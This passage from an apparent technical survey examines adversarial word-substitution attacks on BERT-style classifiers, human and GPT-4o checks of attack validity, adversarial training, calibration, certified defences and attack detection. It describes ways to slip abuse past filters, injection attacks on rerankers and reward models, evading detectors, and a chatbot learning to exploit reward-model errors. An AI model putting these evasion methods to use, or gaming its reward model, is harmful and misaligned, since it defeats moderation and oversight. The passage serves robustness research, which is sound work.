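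Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attempts by TextFooler to attack BERT on MR. Nine succeeded, and several reversed part of the review's meaning. "Impossible" became "conceivable", "beautifully" became "terribly", and "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". The sentence check may have skipped the last review, which has only eight words, but the other two are long enough for it to apply. TextFooler's counter-fitted word embeddings should also have kept these pairs apart.

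A good sentiment classifier changes its prediction when the sentiment changes, so an attack that reverses the sentiment will usually succeed if its constraints fail to catch the reversal. Trying many candidates makes such failures more common, because the search tends to find errors in the constraints as well as in the classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) extends this idea by attacking the constraints themselves.

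Thresholds also vary widely. In TextAttack's 2020 recipes, BAE and BERT-Attack both use the Universal Sentence Encoder, but BAE requires a cosine of at least 0.936 and BERT-Attack only 0.2, which allow angles of up to about 21 and 78 degrees. BAE compares a window of 15 words around the change and, like TextFooler's recipe, skips the check on shorter texts, whereas BERT-Attack compares the whole text. One new word is a fifteenth of BAE's window but only a two-hundredth of a 200-word review, so comparing whole texts is more lenient on long reviews even at the same threshold.

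BERT-Attack's similarity threshold of 0.2 rejects very little. Even a typical sentence from OpenAttack's GAN attack, with a similarity of 0.26 to the original, would have passed.

### Resetting the thresholds to match human judgement

Morris and colleagues wanted to know which thresholds people would agree with. They first tested TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR, and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues against an LSTM on IMDB, using each attack's usual settings. They randomly picked 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten crowdworkers saw each original beside its altered version and rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

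Morris and colleagues proposed an average rating of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid change. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. On average, the most popular answer for each example got only about five of the workers' ten votes.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the genetic attack, reported that people classified its examples correctly and found them similar to the originals. The wording of the question may partly explain why the two results differ. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. Both results could also be right, because a text can keep its label while losing some of its meaning.

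They also asked crowdworkers to guess whether MR sentences were real or computer-altered, using an even mix of originals and TextFooler's examples. The workers were right 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors after the attack than before in 50 percent of TextFooler's examples and 32 percent of the genetic attack's. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

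To reset the thresholds, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between words. They then generated examples with sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 examples at each level. At 0.98, the average rating reached "agree". This figure isn't directly comparable with BAE's 0.936, because Morris and colleagues had replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder with a version of BERT trained to judge similarity.

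They combined the two thresholds with a grammar check and left TextFooler's search unchanged. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. MNLI, like SNLI, is a dataset of sentence pairs.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5), before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
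| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The altered texts also became harder to spot, and workers were right 58.8 percent of the time. The word threshold caused most of the drop. On MR, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6 to 52.9 percent, while removing the sentence check raised it to 28.7 percent and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6 percent.

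Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the changes have to preserve meaning and grammar. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the low success rates are partly due to the attack having few substitutes left to try. Strict thresholds reject good substitutes along with bad ones, and Berger and colleagues later found that a word threshold of 0.9 leaves most words with no substitute. BERT's true vulnerability to valid rewordings could therefore be well above 10.6 percent on MR.

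Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic attack came from its more lenient constraints. When they gave both searches TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search did slightly better, scoring 95.0 percent on MR against 91.1 percent for TextFooler's search.

### How 378 readers labelled the output of nine attacks

Asking people to label the altered text is a direct test of whether the original label still fits. Many papers that introduced attacks did this on a very small scale. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that the TextFooler paper used two human judges and the BAE paper used three. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 people and used TextAttack to run nine word-level attacks against DistilBERT on IMDB, MR and Yelp.

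In the first part of the study, each participant saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time in random order. They labelled each text positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. The texts had at most 50 words, and the researchers balanced the sample across attacks and across small and large changes.

Participants gave 71.86 percent of the altered texts the correct label, so Dyrmishi and colleagues say that people would put the other 28.14 percent in a different class. But people also mislabelled 11.22 percent of the originals, so some of these errors were ordinary mistakes. A rough correction is possible when there are two labels. Let a be the share of originals that people label correctly, m the share of altered texts to which they give the original label, and v the share of altered texts that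 are valid. If people are equally accurate on altered texts, and each invalid text deserves the opposite label, then

m = v × a + (1 − v) × (1 − a), so v = (m + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

With a = 0.8878 and m = 0.7186, v is about 0.78, so about 22 percent of the altered texts were invalid. The table's last column applies the same correction to five of the attacks.

| Attack | Given the correct label | Judged computer-altered | Estimated valid |
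|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 57% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 67% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 77% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 96% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 78% |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

The estimates are approximate, since clumsy wording can make even a valid text harder to label and some altered texts have no clear label, but the differences between attacks are still large. People labelled BAE's texts hardly better than chance, so much of its success rate is probably spurious. TextFooler did much better than the study by Morris and colleagues might suggest. Its changes often damage the meaning, but they usually preserve the label on short sentiment reviews.

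BAE did worse than BERT-Attack despite its far stricter similarity threshold. Some of the texts may have been too short for BAE's check to apply. Both attacks also take their substitutes from a language model rather than a list of synonyms. The threshold in a recipe is a poor guide to whether its output is valid.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of words changed and validity, although larger changes did make texts less clear and more suspicious. Morris and colleagues preferred to check grammar automatically because it follows rules, but participants in the larger study by Dyrmishi and colleagues saw new errors in 40.6 percent of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7 percent.

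### The human filtering behind Adversarial GLUE

A researcher can remove invalid examples, rather than estimate how many there are, and publish the rest as a fixed test. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) does this for five tasks from GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tests. The tasks include sentiment analysis on SST-2 and recognising questions with the same meaning.

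Wang and colleagues generated examples by attacking BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Automatic filters kept only examples that fooled all three. For word-level attacks, they also removed texts with more than 15 percent of the words changed. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining text. To qualify, a worker had to label at least 85 percent of 20 practice examples correctly. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of the five workers chose its original label.

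On SST-2, filtering cut TextFooler's success rate from 95.38 percent to 8.97 percent, removing about 91 percent of its successes. The automatic filters removed 60 to 80 percent of the examples, many of them because they failed to fool the other models, which has nothing to do with validity. Among the rest, 30 to 40 percent failed because the annotators disagreed, and 20 to 30 percent because they agreed on a different label. This breakdown doesn't support the abstract's claim that around 90 percent of examples from most attacks either changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

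If we take the middle of each range, the automatic filters keep 30 of every 100 successful examples. Workers disagree about 10 or 11 of these and give 7 or 8 a new label, which leaves 12. Workers therefore reject about 60 percent of the 30 texts, but they clearly relabel only a quarter of the 30. The curated success rate underestimates how often TextFooler finds a valid example, because it excludes valid texts that fooled only one model.

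Wang and colleagues did not apply this process to human-written examples or to attacks that add distractions, such as a random web address or "and true is true". They considered these valid by definition or because people had already checked them. The final test set has 4,978 examples.

Models still did badly on AdvGLUE. BERT-large scored 33.68, compared with 85.76 on ordinary GLUE, and the best model, DeBERTa, scored 60.86 instead of 92.67. This is good evidence that bad labels don't explain all adversarial errors. However, Wang and colleagues chose many of the examples because they had fooled several similar models, so the scores don't measure how often an attack on a new model would find a valid error.

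### GPT-4o as a judge

Paying five people to label every altered text is expensive, and a language model can label them in minutes. In their 2026 paper on LBA, the label-only attack, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the altered texts and mark whether each was fully understandable. The table compares LBA with HLA, the older genetic attack, on texts generated against BERT with the smallest query budget.

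| Dataset | Originals labelled correctly | Correct label, HLA | Correct label, LBA | Fully understood, HLA | Fully understood, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 28.4% | 38.0% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 92.6% | 94.7% | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 61.0% | 91.9% | 32.2% | 68.0% |

An altered text can evidently keep its label but be hard to read. GPT-4o labelled 87.4 percent of the news items altered by LBA correctly but reported fully understanding only 15.5 percent. Guo and colleagues don't give the comprehension figure for the original items, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty the attack caused.

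The MR result allows a success rate to be recalculated. All the label-only attacks succeeded on 90.66 percent of the texts, and GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.20 percent of LBA's altered texts. Counting only those as valid gives

0.9066 × 0.6620 = 0.600

The success rate falls from about 91 to 60 percent. Some of GPT-4o's disagreements are probably mistakes, since it also mislabelled 8.5 percent of the originals. The correction used for the human study raises the estimated share of valid texts to 69.5 percent and the success rate to 63 percent. BERT is therefore still easy to fool on MR, but in about three in ten of the recorded successes, the altered text probably no longer deserved its original label.

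Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered texts per attack and dataset. The volunteers gave LBA's texts the correct label 70.4 percent of the time on MR and 90.6 percent on IMDB. These figures are close to GPT-4o's, but the volunteers judged texts from a run with a larger query budget. A proper check would measure how often people and GPT-4o agree on the same texts.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the originals compares well with that of people in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, although the texts were different. But a language model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the victim model. Guo and colleagues also attacked a model they call GPT-4o, and succeeded on 71.68 percent of MR reviews with the smallest budget. The version name they give is that of a "mini" model, so victim and judge may not be identical, but similar models can share weaknesses. If a synonym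 swap fools both BERT and the judge, the judge will reject a text that still deserves its original label, and the count of successful attacks will leave out a real error by the victim.

A language model can also accept texts that no longer deserve their original label. This is especially likely if the attack uses the model as a filter, because the search will then favour texts that the model wrongly accepts, as it does with a sentence encoder. A language model is useful for sorting thousands of texts, but a tester still needs a random sample with human labels to measure how often the model wrongly accepts or rejects a text, and should keep that sample out of the search.

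### Does a change have to be hard to notice?

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* says an adversarial change must be hard for people to notice. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject this requirement for security research. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still insult the reader, and doesn't care if the reader notices the odd spelling.

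In one example, PWWS disguises an offensive sentence by replacing "place" with "topographic" and "toaster" with "wassailer", which makes the sentence nearly meaningless. A real attacker would instead put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end. Anyone can see these changes, but the offensive message survives. Under the usual standard, PWWS is the more sophisticated attack, although its version is useless to the attacker.

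Chen and colleagues still put validity among the most important goals, along with fooling the filter and using few queries, and rank small changes and good style lower. They also object that researchers often claim to reveal security problems but test on sentiment analysis, where there may be no attacker. For their own tests, they collected datasets on misinformation, fake reviews, toxic language, spam and sensitive information.

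The ROCKET attack uses six simple rules, such as inserting a space, swapping two letters or adding distracting words, and needs only the classifier's predicted label. On a dataset of offensive tweets, it succeeded 72.4 percent of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, whereas TextFooler succeeded 10.4 percent of the time with an average of 78 queries. But on the SpamAssassin emails, ROCKET succeeded only 1.1 percent of the time, and none of the reported attacks exceeded 2.2 percent.

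Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, reply that some attackers need natural text. A fake review is worthless if customers can tell that a program wrote it, and standard security advice is to look for errors in phishing emails. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often attackers need to go unnoticed, which depends on who reads the message. Morris and colleagues mention the opposite extreme, in which people who download an illegal copy of a document know that somebody altered it to get past a filter and don't mind.

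Tonni and colleagues also argue that suspicion is a matter of degree. In one example from Morris and colleagues' data, one of ten judges thought a computer had altered the original review, and seven thought the same of TextFooler's version, which contained the phrase "paper lean favours qualities". The judges split five to five on another altered review. Such differences are lost in a yes-or-no verdict, so Tonni and colleagues collected ratings on a scale and trained a model to predict them.

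A security test should check whether the altered message still achieves its sender's purpose. The recipient of a spam email must be able to tell what is on sale and how to buy it, and the insult in an abusive post must be clear. A phishing email must be believable as well as clear, so a tester should also measure how many recipients become suspicious.

When a test measures language understanding and there is no real attacker whose aims matter, the tester wants to know whether the classifier reads a text as people do. People must therefore agree on the altered text's label. An obvious typo is acceptable if everyone can still read the word, but an ambiguous sentence is not, even if it looks unedited. The judges should label each text without seeing the original, which could influence them. They should also label some unaltered texts so that the tester can distinguish the attack's effects from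 the judges' ordinary mistakes.

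## Using attacks to train and test defences

A successful attack produces a text that the classifier gets wrong. If the text is valid, the developer already knows its correct label and can use it for training as well as testing. Goyal and colleagues find that most defences for text rely on training with such examples. Other defences detect or undo the attack's changes before classification, or prove that a certain set of changes can't alter the prediction.

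### The training loop

In adversarial training, the developer looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

minimise over θ: E [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

B(x) is again the set of texts that an attacker may turn x into, and L is the loss for the correct label y. Nobody can search all of B(x), so an attack stands in for the inner maximum. TextAttack includes a command for this, and Morris and colleagues describe the loop as follows:

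1. Train the classifier on the original texts for several epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)
2. Run an attack on each training text.
3. Replace the original texts with the altered ones, keep the original labels, and continue training.
4. After some epochs, attack the training texts again and replace the old altered versions.

The last step matters because the classifier changes as it learns. It may learn that "The plot is thin but the ensemble is agreeable" is positive and still fail on a version with "charming", and only a new attack would find that failure.

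Step 3 assumes that every altered text is valid. If TextFooler turns "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", the loop trains the classifier to label the second phrase as positive.

### TextAttack's experiment from 2020

Morris and colleagues tried the loop on the small LSTM they had trained on 3,000 SST-2 examples. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy without an attack and under five attacks. The Pruthi attack makes typos in a limited number of words.

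| Tested under | No adversarial training | Trained against DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | Trained against DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | Trained against TextFooler, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.30% | 76.38% | 73.16% | 61.85% |
| TextFooler | 2.23% | 4.78% | 13.42% | 29.63% |
| BAE | 25.51% | 27.63% | 32.77% | 39.36% |
| DeepWordBug | 23.46% | 35.07% | 44.74% | 40.09% |
| Pruthi | 59.01% | 57.08% | 58.28% | 52.60% |
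| HotFlip | 64.57% | 65.06% | 66.87% | 55.75% |

Training against TextFooler raised the classifier's accuracy under that attack from 2.23 to 29.63 percent, but cut its ordinary accuracy from 77.30 to 61.85 percent. Accuracy also rose by 17 points under DeepWordBug and 14 points under BAE. It fell by 6 points under Pruthi and 9 points under HotFlip because the classifier gave fewer correct answers before the attacks began. The share of those correct answers that the attacks flipped also fell, from 24 to 15 percent for Pruthi and from 16 to 10 percent for HotFlip.

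An ordinary accuracy of 61.85 percent is poor for a task with two labels. A program that calls every review positive would score about 50 percent on a balanced test set, and no attack could lower that score. The program would be useless, yet under four of the five attacks its accuracy would beat or come close to that of the LSTM trained against TextFooler. A gain in accuracy under attack is therefore worth little if ordinary accuracy has dropped towards guessing.

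Training against DeepWordBug lowered ordinary accuracy much less, by 4 points after 75 epochs, and raised accuracy under DeepWordBug by 21 points. The protection against word substitution was weaker, and accuracy under TextFooler was still only 13.42 percent. Part of the large drop in ordinary accuracy in the TextFooler run may come from replacing all the original texts with altered ones, many of them clumsy or invalid.

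### A cheaper attack for training

By 2021, many papers had shown that training a model against an attack helps it resist that same attack. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) tested whether it also helps against other attacks. Yoo and Qi first had to make the training faster. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, so a single pass over their 20,000 training reviews would have taken about four days.

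The A2T attack took 5,988 seconds for the same 1,000 reviews. It ranks words by the size of the gradient at each word's embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass instead of a query for every word. Making only this change to TextFooler cut its time to 8,760 seconds. A2T also checks sentence similarity with a version of DistilBERT that needs a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder.

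Yoo and Qi kept the original texts in the training set and minimised the sum of two losses:

L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, A(x), y)

A(x) is the altered text, and they set α to 1 to weight both losses equally. They trained for one epoch on original texts and three with altered ones, generating new altered texts before each of those three. They aimed to add altered texts equal to 20 percent of the training set, and found that adding more did not reliably make the model more robust.

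The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT before and after training with A2T. PSO is the particle swarm attack.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% to 12.7% | 20.9% to 13.2% | 25.4% to 11.5% | 53.3% to 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% to 66.0% | 91.6% to 90.6% | 55.9% to 57.9% | 97.5% to 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% to 46.7% | 52.6% to 51.5% | 37.8% to 34.4% | 76.7% to 75.9% |
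| PWWS | 87.5% to 70.9% | 82.1% to 80.4% | 67.9% to 65.4% | 98.5% to 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% to 16.5% | 81.6% to 73.2% | 40.3% to 26.4% | 92.1% to 89.1% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 94.0% to 94.5% | 85.4% to 85.6% | 96.3% to 96.7% | 90.3% to 90.2% |

This training did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and it worked well against A2T itself. It also gave useful protection against other attacks on IMDB, but only slight protection on MR and SNLI, where TextFooler still succeeded more than nine times in ten. Yoo and Qi stress that attack success rates fell in nearly all their comparisons, but many fell by only one or two percentage points. A2T draws its substitutes from the same embeddings as TextFooler but filters them more strictly, so the training examples probably did not include the harsher changes that TextFooler allows.

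A second version, A2T-MLM, takes its substitutes from a masked language model. Training with it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy from 85.4 to 83.8 percent on MR and from 90.3 to 87.9 percent on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that its substitutes often change a text's meaning, so the model trains on wrong labels. This fits Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that people label BAE's texts little better than chance.

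Some of the benefit of A2T training may come simply from more varied training data. When Yoo and Qi added back-translated texts instead of adversarial ones, the A2T attack's success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9 to 33.1 percent.

The model trained with A2T was also tested on 1,000 texts per attack that had fooled ordinary BERT. It correctly labelled 94.0 percent of TextFooler's IMDB texts and 57.6 percent of its MR texts. But when TextFooler searched for new changes against the trained model, it succeeded on 66.0 percent of IMDB texts and 90.6 percent of MR texts. Testing on old adversarial examples can show that a model has learned to handle those examples, but it can't replace running a new attack on the model.

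### Transfer between different kinds of attack

All the attacks in that study substitute words. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared a wider range. Their victims were models that score texts instead of labelling them. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query, a reranker puts those passages in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's responses. They used two families of attack:

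- **Perturbations** edit the existing text with simple character and word edits, with swaps guided by gradients as in HotFlip, or with swaps proposed by a masked language model. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage rises to first place, or if a rejected response scores higher than the preferred one.
- **Content injection** inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text, or inserts the search query into an irrelevant passage. An unrelated sentence counts as a success if it raises the score at all, and an inserted query does if the passage then ranks first.

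For training, Tamber and colleagues made one-step versions of the simple edits, HotFlip swaps and injections. They generally penalised the model when an altered text scored higher than its original. They also used projected gradient descent (PGD), which shifts the embeddings in the direction that increases the loss, without producing real words, and trained models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. Finally, they combined all the methods except paraphrasing, which had helped little.

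The table gives attack success rates against the reranker at medium training strength. The brackets show the average number of edit steps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 3.05% |
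| HotFlip | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| PGD | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Injection | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of perturbation made the others slower. After training on simple edits, for instance, HotFlip needed an average of 106 steps instead of 62. But this training didn't help against sentence injection, and training against injection made perturbation attacks slightly easier. For the reward model, however, injection training raised the average number of simple edits needed from 98 to 163. Developers therefore can't assume that training against one attack will protect against another, or that the results for one type of model will hold for another.

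The combined method gave the broadest protection, and the reranker's average score on ordinary search tasks rose from 61.5 to 62.4. Most perturbation attacks still succeeded, partly because Tamber and colleagues allowed 512 steps with 256 candidates per step. They set these high limits because lower ones made the models look more robust than they were. The number of steps is more informative here than the success rate, since a hundred guided edits may make an irrelevant passage relevant.

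### Scores that hide the important words

An attack can also fail because the defence deprives the search of information. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, show how this happens when a classifier is extremely confident. A classifier first computes a number for each label, its logit, and then converts the logits into scores. With two labels, let m be the positive logit minus the negative one. The positive score is

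p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

T is the temperature, normally 1. The prediction is positive whenever m is above zero, so changing T can't correct any errors. Lowering T only pushes the scores towards 0 and 1.

Take the review "The plot is thin but the cast is delightful" again, with invented values for m:

| Text | m | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.982 | 1 − 2 × 10^−174 |
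| "delightful" deleted | 1.0 | 0.731 | 1 − 4 × 10^−44 |
| "cast" deleted | 3.5 | 0.971 | 1 − 10^−152 |

At a temperature of 1, deleting "delightful" lowers the score by 0.251 and deleting "cast" lowers it by 0.011, so TextFooler tries to replace "delightful" first. At 0.01, a computer rounds the scores for the original text and both shortened versions to exactly 1, so both words appear to have no importance.

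The search for substitutes fails in the same way. Suppose "agreeable" lowers m by 2.5 and "ensemble" lowers it by 2. Neither changes the label alone, but together they bring m to −0.5, which makes the prediction negative. At a temperature of 1, the score falls to 0.818 after the first swap, so TextFooler keeps it and succeeds with the second. At 0.01, the score is still 1 after either swap, so TextFooler keeps neither and reports failure. Yet the overconfident classifier would also label "The plot is thin but the ensemble is agreeable" negative.

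Gradient-based attacks have the same difficulty. For the original review, the slope of the score, p(1 − p)/T, is 0.018 at a temperature of 1 and practically zero at 0.01.

An attacker who can read the logits can undo this by dividing them by a suitable number, called the temperature. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised the average of −log p over held-out texts, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This is a standard way to calibrate a classifier. They attacked the rescaled model, then tested the original model on the resulting texts. The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on MR. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training that had shown promise for images.

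| Model | No attack | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 37.7% |
| The same, attacked after calibration | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% | 31.4% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| DDi-AT, attacked after calibration | 87.9% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 31.8% |

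Lowering the temperature of an ordinary model tripled its accuracy under TextFooler without changing any of its predictions. DDi-AT seemed to do slightly better, but calibration removed nearly all of its advantage. Raina and colleagues traced the unintended overconfidence to a step that rescales the gradients during training. When they added this step to ordinary training, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2 percent, then fell to 18.8 percent after calibration.

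Extreme underconfidence, with every score close to 50 percent, affected TextFooler much less, leaving accuracy at 21.0 percent. Calibration did not help the attacker in this case. Raina and colleagues instead tried different temperatures, attacked held-out texts at each one, and chose the temperature that lowered accuracy the most. This brought accuracy back down to 17.8 percent.

They also found that training at a high temperature gave a modest gain in robustness that remained after calibration, so the gain doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker. With a temperature of 200 during training, the model has to push its logits further apart to reach the same confidence. Accuracy under TextFooler after calibration rose from 18.8 to 26.8 percent, while ordinary accuracy fell by one point.

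### Attacks designed against the defence

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack, and a defence can loosen this bound by disrupting one particular search. Because the published recipes are fixed, a developer can end up with a model that defeats them without removing its errors. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack, so the tester has to do the same, by asking what information the attack needs, whether the defence removes it, and how else the attacker could get it.

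Rescaling the logits is one such adaptation. An attacker can't recover the logits if a service returns only rounded scores, but label-only attacks don't use scores. The temperature doesn't affect the labels, so it can't affect these attacks. In tests by Guo and colleagues, label-only attacks succeeded on about nine in ten MR texts with at most 50 queries per text.

A tester can also attack an undefended model and try the resulting texts on the defended one. If these texts fool the defended model more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack must be missing errors. Raina and colleagues found that texts made this way lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but by less than calibration did.

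An attacker can defeat some defences just by using more computation. Jia and colleagues point out that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a character-level model against a fast attack, and that a slower, more thorough search still fooled it.

A chatbot trained to produce responses that a reward model scores highly may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which makes it an attacker that adapts automatically. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had been given combined adversarial training at medium strength. Under the stronger of two limits on how far the chatbot could drift, a language model acting as judge rated the second chatbot's responses better 46.1 percent of the time and the first's better 39.9 percent of the time, with the rest tied. The advantage is small, but the attacker in this test had learned to exploit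 each reward model separately.

### Guarantees for a fixed set of substitutions

Certification avoids the question of whether the attack was good enough. Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes a worst-case loss u for all permitted substitutions at once, to train classifiers as well as to check them. They minimised

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × u

and gradually increased κ and the size of the boxes around the word embeddings during training. They compared this with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly reworded copies of each training text. The table shows the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

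| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random rewording | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Against the best possible attacker on these reviews, the accuracy of the network with certified training must be between 74.2 and 75.0 percent, while that of the network trained on random rewordings could be anywhere from 0.3 to 35.2 percent.

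Random rewording probably helps so little because it rarely produces the texts that cause errors. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) examined regions around texts and found that in 90.66 percent of them, a model withstood random substitutions with a probability above 0.9. Almost every region contained adversarial examples, but they made up a tiny share of the possible rewordings. An attack searches for these examples, which a few random copies will usually miss.

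Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89 to 81 percent and made each epoch take two to four times as long. But certifying 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

The guarantee also covers only the substitutions on Jia and colleagues' list. A typo, an inserted word or a synonym missing from the list can still change the prediction. A longer list would cover more attacks but also contain more words that change the meaning. Jia and colleagues considered treating all linked neighbours as the same word, but this would have put 19,122 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

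Their method computes bounds through every layer of a network, which makes it hard to apply to large models. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) presents an alternative that needs only the model's outputs and works with BERT. It classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and combines the results. If one label wins by a large enough margin, no permitted set of synonym swaps can change the outcome. SAFER relies on the fact that models classify most random rewordings correctly. Its guarantee applies only to the combined classifier, so a developer who deploys BERT alone doesn't get it.

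### Training a detector on attacks from both toolkits

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered texts. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) built the *TCAB* dataset for this purpose, using TextAttack and OpenAttack to run twelve attacks with at most 500 queries per text. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and another transformer, XLNet, each trained on three sentiment datasets and three datasets of abusive comments. In the abuse datasets, they attacked only toxic comments that the model had recognised as toxic, since few people would want to make a harmless comment look toxic. The dataset contains 1,504,607 successful attacks, along with unaltered texts.

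The dataset supports two main tasks: detecting whether someone has altered a text (attack detection) and identifying which attack they used (attack labelling). Asthana and colleagues argue that many attackers will use whatever public program is most convenient, so identifying the program could help trace a campaign of abuse or misinformation.

Their baseline detector combines a fine-tuned BERT with features of the text, such as unusual characters and awkward phrasing, and features of the victim model, such as its scores and gradients. It detected attacks with an average accuracy of 91.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It correctly identified the specific attack, or an unaltered text, 66.7 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. The victim model's features helped consistently, which gives the owner of a classifier an advantage over an outsider.

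A detector with 91.7 percent accuracy can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 92 percent of altered texts and wrongly flags 8 percent of ordinary ones, and that 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are attacks. It will flag 92 attacks and 792 ordinary texts, so only about one warning in ten will be correct. The detector could select texts for closer inspection, but blocking everything it flags would anger many ordinary users.

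Asthana and colleagues also had five crowdworkers rate each of 5,581 altered texts. By these ratings, about 81 percent of the abuse examples kept their original label, but only 51 percent of the sentiment examples did. One attack had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The sentiment criterion was somewhat strict, because a positive or negative review counted as changed if the workers' median rating was neutral. Examples whose label has changed do less harm in training a detector than in adversarial training, since a detector only has to learn that a program altered the text. But a detector trained on them may learn to spot clumsy substitutions that a careful attacker would avoid.

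The training and test texts came from the same twelve attacks, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the detector would recognise a new attack. None of those attacks tried to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about the detector could add it to the goal function and accept only texts that fool the classifier and that the detector labels as unaltered.

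## Attack evaluations of large language models and content classifiers

A large language model can classify text without fine-tuning. The developer writes an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word", adds the review, and reads the label from the model's reply. The attacks in TextAttack and OpenAttack can run against such a system once a wrapper converts the reply into a label, but the results are harder to obtain and interpret than those for a fine-tuned BERT classifier, which returns a score for each label.

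### What changes when the victim is prompted

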